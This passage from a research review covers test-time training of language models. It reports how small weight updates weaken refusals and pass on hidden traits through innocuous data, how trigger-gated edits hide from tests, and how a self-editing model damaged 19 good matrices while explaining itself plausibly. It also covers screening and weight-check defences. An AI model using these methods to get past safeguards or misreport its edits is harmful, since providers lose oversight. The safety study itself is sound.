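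von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved a general version. They gave explicit weights with which one layer of linear attention performs one gradient step on a squared-error loss. They also trained single layers of this kind on simple regression problems, in which the model has to infer a linear rule from examples, and the trained weights matched their construction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) adds a reason for the match: on such data, the lowest loss a single linear attention layer can reach is the one it gets by implementing a gradient step.

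### From linear attention to real models

Ordinary language models use *softmax* attention, which converts the products of the query and keys into percentages that add up to 100. In the example above, the query (1, 1) matches both keys equally well, so each value gets a weight of 50% and the output is 2.5. Doubling the query to (2, 2) leaves the output at 2.5, but it would double the output of any fixed W. So no single weight matrix can reproduce softmax attention, even with two tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues removed the softmax for their construction and expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

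Theorists have since studied setups closer to ordinary models. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) covers softmax attention and classification, the kind of problem in the refusal example, though its transformer has to output a weight vector instead of just an answer.

The best-known evidence from language models comes from *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022). They tested two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks. They either put up to 32 solved examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples, once each and in the same order, changing only the matrices that produce keys and values. In-context learning also corrected 86% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one.

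Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because the smaller model answered an average of 75.5% of all the questions correctly with examples in its prompt. Dai and colleagues also compared how the two methods changed the output of the attention layers. The changes were related but far from identical. Their average cosine similarity was 0.186 in one model and 0.225 in the other, where 1 would mean the same direction and random changes scored about 0.

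Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, are the main critics. They make three points:

- The hand-built weights in the theory look unlike those of real models. To follow von Oswald and colleagues' construction at the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero. In the real model, far fewer are close to zero.
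- In-context learning depends on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on the whole batch averages over them, so their order makes no difference. Even variants that process the examples one at a time were less sensitive to order than in-context learning.
- The outputs differ. Shen and colleagues compared the ten most probable next tokens. Two prompts with the same examples in a different order agreed more with each other than either did with a fine-tuned model.

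They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. However, in most of their experiments they fine-tuned for 200 passes over at most eight examples, which raises the risk of overfitting, while Dai and colleagues trained for a single pass. They also could not test every subset of weights that might serve as the implicit model. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent in general, but weaker evidence against the claim that it loosely resembles a few small steps of gradient descent.

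A newer line of work drops the claim about how the model learns and asks only whether some weight change would reproduce the effect of a context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found that one always does, except in a degenerate case. Let a be the output of an attention layer without the context, a_C its output with the context, and W the first weight matrix that follows. The smallest change that makes up for removing the context is

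ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, let W = (2, 3), a = (1, 0) and a_C = (1, 1). With the context, the result is W·a_C = 5. The formula adds 3 × (1, 0) to the weights, which makes them (5, 3). Without the context, the new weights give the same result, (5, 3)·a = 5.

But this change fits only one token. Suppose the same context moves another token's attention output from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The correct result is then 6, but the patched weights give 3. This second token needs its own patch, (0, 3), which makes the weights (2, 6). Dherin and colleagues therefore think that no single fixed update can represent a context exactly in a general transformer. They also point out that one can write any sequence of weight changes as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss, so the gradient form is weak evidence by itself. Their experiments provide better evidence, because the implied changes and real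 fine-tuning steps pointed in similar directions, though the models tested had learned only simple regression.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the formula to every token position and to later layers, again testing it on regression. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to the designs of current open models. Goldwaser's team gave Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 a prompt asking for a weather forecast for Mars, then removed the prompt and computed new weights for every token of the reply. At 32-bit precision, the patched model produced the same tokens as the original had with the prompt. At 16-bit precision, it matched 87.5% of them, and all of them once the team made the calculation more stable. The team cautions that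 this doesn't show that the model actually runs such a learning procedure when it reads a prompt.

A fixed update can approximate the effect of a context. Dherin and colleagues averaged the patches for up to 100 queries into one static patch, and in a single-layer model its answers to new queries came close to those with the full context. According to *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026), reading a context still differs from fine-tuning because it amounts to a weight change whose step sizes the model recomputes for every query, whereas fine-tuning makes one change and keeps it.

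The objection to premise 2 therefore succeeds in part. A context also causes unseen internal changes, so a provider that tolerates them there can't reject a weight update merely because the changes it causes are unseen. But in a real model a context and an update aren't interchangeable, and a safeguard can do more with a context than with an update.

### What a provider can do with context

An inspector can read the context word by word, quote the passage that seems to have caused an answer, delete it and run the model again. Chlon and Huang used this kind of test to check whether a passage supports a claim. A language model judged the claim once with the passage and once without it, and the difference between the two judgments separated sufficient from insufficient evidence with an AUC of 0.91.

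Even deleting a passage from a prompt takes some care. A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a *cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Chlon and Huang point out that every entry after the deleted passage already contains information from it, so hiding the passage from attention isn't enough. The system has to rebuild the later entries, which takes one ordinary run over the remaining text and leaves nothing of the passage behind.

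Removing one item from a weight update can be much harder than removing it from the context. In the linear example, deleting the token with value 3 from the context lowers the output from 5 to 2. Subtracting 3 × (0, 1) from W = (2, 3) has the same effect, because both tokens contributed to a single step from zero. Subtraction no longer works after several steps. In the refusal example, the first step lowered the first weight by 1.46, and the second, on the same question, lowered it by only 0.77 because the model was already more willing to comply. Subtracting the first step would leave the weight at 0.23, but a model trained only once on the question has a weight of −0.46. In general, the service has to go back to the old weights and train again without the unwanted item.

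Updates can also outlast the text that produced them. Chlon and Huang trained a small transformer on regression problems and gave it up to 1,024 examples. When its context could hold only the last eight, further examples didn't help unless the model was fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning reduced the number of bits needed to predict 16 new cases by 0.9 with 32 examples and by 10.7 with 1,024. It brought no gain when all the examples fitted into the context. In this experiment, weight updates were most useful when the relevant text had left the context, so an inspector reading the context would no longer find it.

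An update may also affect more than its own subject. Chlon and Huang show that when fine-tuning changes all the weights, new and old data must share limited storage. This sets an upper limit but doesn't predict what a model will forget. The toy case is an extreme example because one weight has to encode both caution about toxic substances and helpfulness about bleach. Using an adapter doesn't rule out such effects, because the model answers every question with the sum of the adapter and the original weights. Text in the context can also affect unrelated answers, but only while it is there.

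The November 2026 comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues shows that an agent can learn different habits from the same experience depending on whether that experience is kept in its context or used to train its weights. In the weights-only condition, one version of the agent learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours attempts with above-average rewards, and its average success rate rose from 28.8% to 37.0%. Keeping earlier attempts in the context raised the score more, but it also led the agent to skip checks. In the last database task of one run, none of the 16 attempts with retained context ran a trial query before submitting an answer, while all 16 attempts with the original weights and all 16 with the GRPO-trained weights did.

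When Mirtaheri and colleagues combined GRPO with in-context learning, the trial queries at first became rarer and then returned to nearly their original frequency. The weight update corrected a bad habit that the context had encouraged. The comparison doesn't cleanly test the theory, because GRPO learns from rewards while in-context learning imitates earlier attempts. Still, the result would be hard to explain if a weight update were just a context stored elsewhere.

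Another version of the agent learned by *self-distillation*. The training program showed a copy of the model a successful attempt at the task, or feedback on a failed one, and trained the agent to make the same predictions without seeing this extra text. The method deliberately transfers the text's influence into the weights, so that the agent no longer needs the text itself. It did not always help, and the average success rate fell slightly, to 27.1%. On tasks that involved managing files through a set of apps, the rate fell from 57.7% to 44.8%. The researchers had chosen the update to improve the agent, and they could inspect all the text that went into it.

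With fixed weights, a model's behaviour depends only on its context and some randomness. A provider can replay a suspicious exchange, or test thousands of prompts before release and expect the results to hold afterwards. Once an update changes the weights, the provider can no longer expect this. Premise 2 therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that an update can change the model's answer even when the context stays the same.

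### The update comes from recorded text

The most direct objection is to premise 3. A service computes its update from text that normally passes through its own systems. If the provider has stored the old weights θ, the training text D, the settings λ and any random choices made during training, it can recompute the updated weights θ′. In the toy case, the starting weights, the bleach question and the learning rate of 2 always give −0.46. The provider can then test the rebuilt model on any prompt. On this view, the whole system still depends only on text and known settings, and the safeguard just has to check more of the text.

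If the objection holds, an update can be recorded, and its unreadable numbers matter less because investigators can question the rebuilt model instead of studying its weights. Unforeseen effects are a harder problem for the objection. The bleach question was the only training text, and nothing in it suggests that refusals of a different, harmful request will fall by 25 percentage points. For real services, the objection depends on whether their logs are complete enough to reproduce θ′, and on how often harmless-looking text has harmful effects.

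## Whether a record of the training text shows what an update did

A provider that logs every input to an update can rebuild the updated model θ′ after the service has deleted it, but the user's prompt is rarely the only input.

### What the log has to contain

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that lets a client check fine-tuning done by another company. The system saves the complete state of the training run at intervals, so an auditor can restart from one of these points and compare results. The weights are only part of that state. AdamW, a common training algorithm, uses running averages of earlier gradients and their squares to compute each step, so two runs with identical weights but different averages take different next steps.

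For test-time training, a complete log would include:

- the starting weights, with any adapter left over from earlier turns
- the training text in its exact order, including whatever the service generated or added, such as sampled responses, rewards and altered copies of examples
- the settings, such as the learning rate, number of steps, adapter rank and choice of layers
- the running averages, if the service keeps them from one update to the next
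- the random seed, which fixes the adapter's initial values and any shuffling
- the type of GPU (the chip that runs the model) and the software versions

The last item matters because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 1000, because 1000.4 rounds to 1000 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds to 1001. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel units, and the order of addition depends on the chip and on how much other work arrives at the same time.

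Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through an eight-billion-parameter model with fixed weights, first one at a time and then alongside other traffic. Typically, the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then quickly diverged. Existing software can force a fixed order of addition, but this cut the system's output by 56% in a test with eleven simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. *CoRun* (2026) reports that it can make matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, up to 36.2 times slower. Both papers propose faster methods; Gond and colleagues' method rechecks only the requests that need reproducible answers.

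Reproducible training looks easier, at least on one type of machine. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), repeated training runs with the same seed did not produce identical weights by default. The software's deterministic mode fixed this with no overhead at that scale, but training in this mode diverged from an ordinary run from the first steps. A provider therefore has to turn the mode on before the update, because the mode can't reproduce an ordinary run afterwards. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 LoRA steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

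Replaying training on a different type of GPU is harder. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculated at higher precision and recorded which way it rounded borderline values, so that an auditor could copy these choices. This gave identical weights on three types of GPU, but training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The largest language model tested had only 117 million parameters. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU, provided the auditor knows which GPU the trainer used.

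An approximate copy is probably enough to find out whether an update made a model much more willing to help with explosives. Exact replay matters more for a borderline answer, where one different token can change the rest, and for proving to an outsider that a particular update happened.

### The recipe and the adapter

The adapter from the earlier estimate has about 8.4 million numbers at two bytes each. If the service trains it on a 2,000-token prompt, the text takes 8 kilobytes at four bytes per token, and the settings, seed and version numbers fit easily in another kilobyte. If the service also learns from 64 sampled responses of 2,000 tokens each, these add about half a megabyte. AdamW's running averages, usually stored at four bytes per number, are much larger than the prompt or the responses.

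| What the provider stores | Per update | For a million updates |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe with the prompt only | 9 kB | 9 GB |
| Recipe with 64 sampled responses | 0.5 MB | 0.5 TB |
| Adapter | 17 MB | 17 TB |
| Adapter and running averages | 84 MB | 84 TB |

The recipe for a prompt-only update takes up almost 1,900 times less space than the adapter. The provider also has to keep the original model, but one copy serves every update. If the log has to support exact replay on other hardware, it would take up more space than the adapter. Srivastava and colleagues' compressed rounding log took 18 to 20 megabytes per step for their 117-million-parameter model, so fifty such steps would need about 900 megabytes, and it would be simpler to save the adapter.

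Session updates complicate the choice because an investigator has to repeat all the earlier updates in order. The provider can shorten this work by saving the full state every few turns.

An outside auditor also needs to know that the provider hasn't falsified the log. In Xia and colleagues' system, the provider commits to its records before learning which steps the auditor will check. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of selecting at least one false step is 5% when there is one and 41% when there are ten. An update made for a single answer may have only 50 steps, so an auditor can repeat all of them and sample which updates to check instead.

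Xia and colleagues don't try to detect harmful training data that the client supplied. With such data, the replay would match the log perfectly, since the provider did exactly what it recorded. A provider that plans for it beforehand can record an update well enough to rebuild it, so the first half of the objection to premise 3 succeeds. It is much less certain that someone reading the record would see a reason to rebuild the update.

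### Traits passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text that gave no hint of what it would learn. They told a "teacher" model in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any completion that broke the number format and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student, GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

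Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter removed 23 to 38% of the number data and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. A person reading those 10,000 lists would find only numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the result to more complicated behaviour. In one experiment, a student learned to answer in French after a female name, though its training data contained neither names nor French. The student needed 90,000 number sequences when it also received the teacher's probabilities for the most likely tokens, and 4.5 million when it received only the numbers.

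Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student shared a starting model. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a small gradient step on a teacher's output moves such a student towards the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internals can best imitate those numbers by learning the same shift. In another model, the same direction affects the numbers differently.

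A shared starting model seems to make subliminal learning much stronger without being essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with many small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% still did, but the median gain was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues instead that a shared starting model is necessary, because the student has to trace the numbers back to the same bias. This disagreement hardly matters for test-time training, because a model that learns from its own output always shares its starting weights with its teacher.

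### Learning from one's own output

Meeting that condition doesn't mean the model will learn anything new. Suppose a model names the owl 12% of the time and trains on all its own answers. Each "owl" answer pushes the owl's score up by 0.88 units, and any other answer pushes it down by 0.12. The average push is 0.12 × 0.88 − 0.88 × 0.12 = 0. In general, the gradient of a model's log-probability, averaged over its own samples, is zero. The model still drifts randomly, but its answers contain no bias that it doesn't already have.

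A bias can enter if some step selects among the responses after one model writes them and before a model learns from them. A majority vote does this by rewarding only some responses. If 20% of the rewarded responses happened to favour owls, the average push in this example would be 0.2 × 0.88 − 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.08, and the preference for owls would grow. It would take an experiment to find out whether voting on mathematical answers selects for unrelated traits in this way.

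The self-distillation in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study is closer to the owl experiment, because in both the teacher differs from the student only in having extra text in its context. Anything in that text that shifts the teacher's predictions could pass into the student's weights, whether or not the developer wanted it to.

Tang and colleagues tested a version in which the student wrote all the training text itself by continuing ordinary documents, while a biased teacher supplied probabilities for each next token. The researchers removed text that mentioned the animal or associated words, but the student still acquired the preference. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. A log of the text would omit the teacher's probabilities, which caused the change, so the provider would also have to store them or enough information to recompute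 them.

Questioning the rebuilt model helps only if the investigator uses the right system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a rank 32 adapter to train a model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Vo and colleagues repeated the owl procedure over ten generations, training each new copy on numbers from the previous one. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although a probe still detected the trait on every question. Two of the three lineages started from teachers chosen because most of their output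 passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical.

Nief and colleagues did not find the effect when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and they consider it fragile. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. Low-rank adapters and an unchanged system prompt make the effect more likely, and a chat service with test-time training would probably have both.

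### Narrow and harmless data

The other well-known surprise involves text with a visible flaw. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. In a comparison set, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this set did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the change. The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

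Other data can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in a 70-billion-parameter model from zero to 40.7%. The size of the adapter also matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that misalignment in coherent prose answers fell from 15.8% to 3.1% as the adapter's rank rose. This pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model but not in smaller ones. If it holds more widely, an adapter can't be assumed safe just because it is very small.

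A careful reader of the training text would notice the insecure code or the bad advice and could stop the update, but couldn't tell from the text how far the damage would spread. Earlier work had shown that even ordinary, useful data can weaken refusal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained models on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7b-Chat fulfilled rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

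He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that most damage a model's safety. They ranked examples by how closely the model's internal activity or gradients on them resembled those on harmful examples. After training on the top 100, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on a random selection. Many of the 100 were lists or mathematics questions. As in the bleach example, harmless text produced training gradients that pointed towards compliance.

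Most of these training runs were far larger than an update for one question. Akyürek and colleagues trained on up to 250 items per puzzle, and a session update at the twelfth turn has learned from only eleven queries. Cloud and colleagues used 40 times as many examples as a puzzle adapter, Betley and colleagues 24 times as many, and Qi and colleagues about 200 times as many. The exception is He and colleagues' set of 100, which is smaller than the training set for one puzzle. But they selected those examples from a large collection, so a similar set would rarely appear in a user's session by chance. These results show that training on harmless-looking text can change a model in harmful ways, but they are weak evidence of how often small updates will do so.

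### Predicting the effect from the data

He and colleagues' ranking suggests that a provider could estimate an update's effect before applying it, even when the text itself gives no warning. The best-known method uses *persona vectors*, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues compute each vector v by subtracting the average activity on answers without the trait from the average on answers with it. They then score a training set as

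ΔP = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]·v

where y is the answer to question x in the training data, y′ is the model's own answer to the same question, and a is the internal activity on each. A positive score means that the training answers express more of the trait than the model would by itself. Across many training sets, this score predicted how strongly the model would show the trait after fine-tuning. It could also pick out individual troublesome examples.

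The method suits fine-tuning sets with written answers, but not the perplexity method of Hu and colleagues, which trains on questions alone and so has no y. The model must also answer every training question before the update, which could take longer than the update itself, and someone must already have computed a vector for the relevant trait.

Gradients are a more natural source of information here, because test-time training already computes one. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to screen prompts on a fixed model. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient that would make this reply more likely. It then compares selected parts of that gradient with the same parts of the gradients from a few known harmful prompts. Harmful prompts produced similar gradients. On Llama-2, the method outperformed Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained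 on a large labelled dataset.

The gradient that an update already computes is a different one, since it concerns the training text and not the reply "Sure". A provider can still compare it with a stored gradient for a refusal. For a harmful test request h and a small step,

log P_θ′(refusal|h) ≈ log P_θ(refusal|h) − η ⟨∇ℓ(D), ∇ log P_θ(refusal|h)⟩

This is Hu and colleagues' approximation, applied to refusals. If the term in angle brackets is positive, the update will make refusal less likely.

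In the toy model with two weights, the gradient from the bleach question was (0.73, 0). For the request to hurt someone with a toxic substance, the gradient of the log-probability of refusal is 0.12 × (1, 1). The dot product of the two gradients is positive, so the formula predicts that this refusal will weaken. For the request that names no substance, the dot product is zero, and the refusal rate does stay the same. The predicted size of the change is less reliable. With the learning rate of 2, the formula gives a refusal rate of 74%, while the true rate after the step is 63%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted and true rates are both 87.3%.

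For an adapter with 8.4 million parameters, each comparison takes about 17 million arithmetic operations, which is trivial for a GPU, but the provider would need to recompute the stored gradients as the weights change. A gradient might even reveal a subliminal trait. Blank and colleagues found that gradients on the owl-lover's numbers had a small but consistent component along the direction of the trait. However, that component may be too small to detect in a single query and stand out only when averaged over many examples.

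All these comparisons detect only the changes that the provider thought to test for. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A provider could use this to choose tests, by identifying in advance the questions whose answers are likely to become misaligned and storing gradients for those.

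### Updates written as code

Gradient updates at least start from training data that someone can examine. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), the update is a short program that the model writes itself. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion parameters its graded answers to mathematics problems, access to its own weights and internal activity, and a way to test its edits. They blocked gradients and training algorithms. In the first eight sessions of their main procedure, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew from the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems, mostly because fewer answers ran out of tokens.

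This is almost ideal for replay, because the best edit can be written in one line: add 0.5 to one group of parameters in every linear-attention layer. Fan and colleagues point out that people can read, compare and undo such edits, much as programmers do with changes to software.

Understanding the effect is another matter. An edit from an earlier session had the form

W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

which removes 5% of what the matrix W contributes along a direction u. The model computed u from its internal activity on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and described it as the direction of "excessive reasoning". Fan and colleagues note that researchers already edit models by removing directions in this way. One of the works they cite for it, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), used the technique to disable refusal. The same line of code could therefore shorten a model's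 reasoning or weaken its refusals, depending on the numbers in u. An inspector would have to check how the model obtained them.

The model's own explanation can also be misleading. In a second task, the model had to repair a copy of itself with one corrupted matrix. It found the right matrix but also altered 19 others that it mistook for damaged ones. The full repair raised accuracy from zero to 33%, but repairing only the corrupted matrix would have raised it to 55%. The log contained the complete program and a plausible explanation, but only a test could show that much of the program did harm.

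An inspector can sometimes learn more from the code than from a test. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), a coding agent added abilities to another model behind gates that stay at exactly zero unless a trigger appears, so on unrelated text the edited model computes what the original did. Tests without the trigger would miss the change, but someone reading the code could find the gate.

Long chains of edits make inspection harder. Every session in Fan and colleagues' study started from the original weights, but *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a loop in which a small model edits its current weights and then uses the edited version to propose the next change. The loop keeps an edit if the model answers at least three more of 256 practice questions correctly and does no worse on either half of them. Each program is still readable, but the model that wrote it is a product of all the earlier programs.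 Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every model produced this way for safety and having a person confirm it before use.

### Logs and learning systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act regulates record-keeping and continued learning only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace situations that create risks or amount to a substantial modification. It doesn't explicitly require a log from which someone could rebuild a weight update.

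Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and in the technical documentation. To use this exemption, a provider of a system with test-time training would have to specify beforehand how updates may change the system and its performance, and a log of the training text would not be enough to do that. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new application dates for the high-risk rules as 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

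## Tests of prompt screening and weight checks on models that learn in use

A provider can screen text before a model learns from it, or compare the model's weights before and after the update. In 2026, three research groups tested safeguards on open models that they trained during use. All three measured the *harmful compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

### Updates for a single answer

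Antonelli and colleagues studied one-answer updates on seven models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each of 50 harmful requests and counted a request as fulfilled if at least one answer was harmful. When users could supply harmful training text, the average share of requests fulfilled rose from 4% to more than 90%.

With the harmful examples in their context but no update, the same models fulfilled only 11% of the requests on average. This bears on the objection that an update is just another form of in-context learning, because the models mostly kept refusing after reading the examples but not after training on the same ones.

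In another condition, called self-supervised, the update learned only from the request itself. The average rate rose from 4% to 17%, but the 17% uses each model's highest result from four amounts of training. At any single amount, the average was between 6% and 13%. Among the larger models, the rate for the one with 32 billion parameters never rose above its original 2%. The rate for the one with 70 billion rose from 4% to at most 8%, or from two requests in 50 to four. On the commercial service Tinker, this kind of update had no effect on either of two models, one of which had 120 billion parameters.

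These prompts are harmful requests, which Antonelli and colleagues call clean because the user adds nothing to them. The model trains on the same sentence it then has to answer, so an input classifier can check all the training text. The experiment shows that training on a harmful question can weaken refusal even without a harmful answer to imitate. It provides little evidence about training on harmless questions.

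The updates also made some answers harder for the language model judge to classify correctly. Heavily trained models sometimes produced repetitive or garbled text that began as if complying with the request but contained nothing harmful. When the researchers added 50 such outputs to a benchmark of 300 human-labelled answers, the judge classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. Adding a second judge, which checked whether an answer had any real content, raised accuracy to 92.3%. This was a research judge, but a provider's output classifier could raise false alarms for the same reason.

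### How the weight check works

Antonelli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard that never looks at the training text. It is a *weight check*, which compares the model before and after an update, and it relies on perplexity, the measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A model that has become more willing to give harmful answers should find such answers less surprising. The check has five steps:

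1. The provider collects 100 harmful questions, each with an answer that complies, and keeps this *reference set* secret.
2. It computes the perplexity of each answer with the original weights θ, then with the updated weights θ′.
3. It subtracts the second number from the first, so that a positive result means the answer has become more likely.
4. It divides the mean of the 100 differences by their standard deviation.
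5. It flags the update if the result is above a threshold set in advance for that model.

In symbols, with tᵢ for the answer to question qᵢ,

Dᵢ = PPL_θ(tᵢ | qᵢ) − PPL_θ′(tᵢ | qᵢ)

d = mean(D) / sd(D)

Suppose the original model gives every token of an answer a probability of 1 in 50, and the updated model gives it 1 in 5. The perplexity falls from 50 to 5, so D is 45 for this pair. If perplexity falls by similar amounts for the other pairs, the standard deviation is small and d is large.

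The provider also keeps 100 school mathematics questions with answers written by the original model. The change in the perplexity of these answers shows how much the update has altered the model in general, but the rule for raising an alarm doesn't use this measure.

The researchers tested the check on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using adapters trained on supplied examples. Some of the examples were harmful, and others came from everyday instructions and mathematics problems. The researchers used half of the updates to set the thresholds, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.91. In the other half, the check flagged every harmful update on all four models and at most 2% of the harmless ones.

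The test sets were small, with 49 harmful and 50 harmless updates per model in the second half, so a false alarm rate of 2% means one false alarm. Even for a model with no false alarms in 50 harmless updates, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The harmless examples were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, since none came from subjects such as medicine or computer security, where legitimate questions can resemble dangerous ones.

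The check requires no further training, but the updated model has to process the whole reference set. If each question-and-answer pair takes 40 tokens, the 100 harmful pairs add 4,000 tokens to every update, which could be more than the user's question and the model's answer combined. The provider can compute the original model's figures once and reuse them.

### Sessions with and without updates

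Feng and colleagues tested session updates, in which the adapter stays in use between turns. They ran 100 hostile sessions on each of four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each session had twelve queries and ended with a harmful request, which the model answered but did not train on.

Each session ran twice, once with updates and once with the adapter switched off. The user's queries and the generation settings were the same in both runs, but the model's answers could differ, and those answers became part of the context for later turns. The comparison therefore measures the full effect of enabling updates, including any effect that changed answers had on later ones.

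Enabling updates raised the average harmful compliance rate on the final request from 34.25% to 47.25%, and the rate rose on all four models. But the conversation was already effective without updates, and Qwen3-8B fulfilled 59% of the final requests that way.

To test whether the training text mattered, Feng and colleagues had the model answer the original queries but trained the adapter on harmless queries about the same topic, harmful queries about another topic, or everyday instructions. Each substitution removed most of the increase, so most of the effect depended on training text that was both harmful and on the subject of the final request.

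The effect was also narrow. The researchers took the adapters from the end of the Qwen3-8B sessions and repeated each session's final request without the preceding conversation. The model fulfilled 8% of these requests, compared with 1% when it used the original weights. When they tested each adapter on the final requests from the other 99 sessions, the model fulfilled 2.1%. In Antonelli and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on supplied examples from one category of harm made models comply with requests in other categories too.

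### What prompt screening caught

Feng and colleagues then tested an input classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, on the same hostile sessions. This openly available model labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. It read each of the first eleven queries separately, and the session ended at the first one it labelled unsafe. It stopped all 100 sessions before the final request, on average at turn 6.56. If the service screens each query before learning from it, the adapter has by then trained on an average of five to six queries, but the user can't exploit that training.

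This is good evidence that the attacks could be detected from their text, but weaker evidence about how well screening would work in general, partly because Feng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for harmless sessions. Other measurements of the same classifier's false-alarm rate vary widely. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Ant Group, gives a rate of 0.2% or less on harmless data when the classifier lets controversial text through. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that it judged 91.2% of harmless prompts correctly, a false-alarm rate of 8.8%. Young's harmless prompts included 100 on the same subjects as harmful ones, which may explain part of the gap.

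The difference matters more over a whole conversation. If errors are independent, an error rate of 0.2% per query would wrongly stop about 2% of harmless sessions within eleven queries, and a rate of 8.8% would stop 64%. Real errors probably cluster in conversations about sensitive subjects, so fewer users would be affected, but those users would be stopped often.

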